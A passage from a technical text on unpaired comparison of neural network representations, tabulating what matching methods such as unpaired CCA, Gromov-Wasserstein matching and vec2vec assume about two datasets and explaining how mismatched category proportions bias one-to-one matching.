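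A researcher can compute a spectrum or a heat trace for any dataset, but can attribute a difference in the results to the networks only if both datasets are samples from the same distribution, such as two random halves of one test set. The matching and translation methods need a similar assumption even to find a meaningful correspondence.

| Method | What the two datasets must have in common |
|---|---|
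| Unpaired CCA | The same inputs in an unknown order, or at least corresponding cluster centres |
| Gromov-Wasserstein matching | Corresponding inputs with similar distances between them |
| vec2vec | The same distribution of content |
| GeoWarP and the combined approach of Yin and colleagues | Similar content in roughly similar proportions |
| Latent functional maps | Similar neighbourhood structure, plus any known pairs |
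| Partially paired CCA | For each network, paired and unpaired inputs from one distribution |

The proportion of each category matters because a one-to-one matching has to use every input. If animals make up 50% of one dataset and 90% of another of the same size, at least 40% of the pairs must match an animal with something else, even if the two networks are identical. The Gromov-Wasserstein formula has the same problem because it gives every input equal weight. Resampling the datasets so that their category proportions match would fix this, but it requires labels.

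The assumption fails more seriously for the laboratories' photographs and satellite images, because most of the photographs have no counterpart among the satellite images. A matching method would still return its best fit, but the researcher could not check it without any known pairs. A close fit would show only that the two point clouds have similar shapes.
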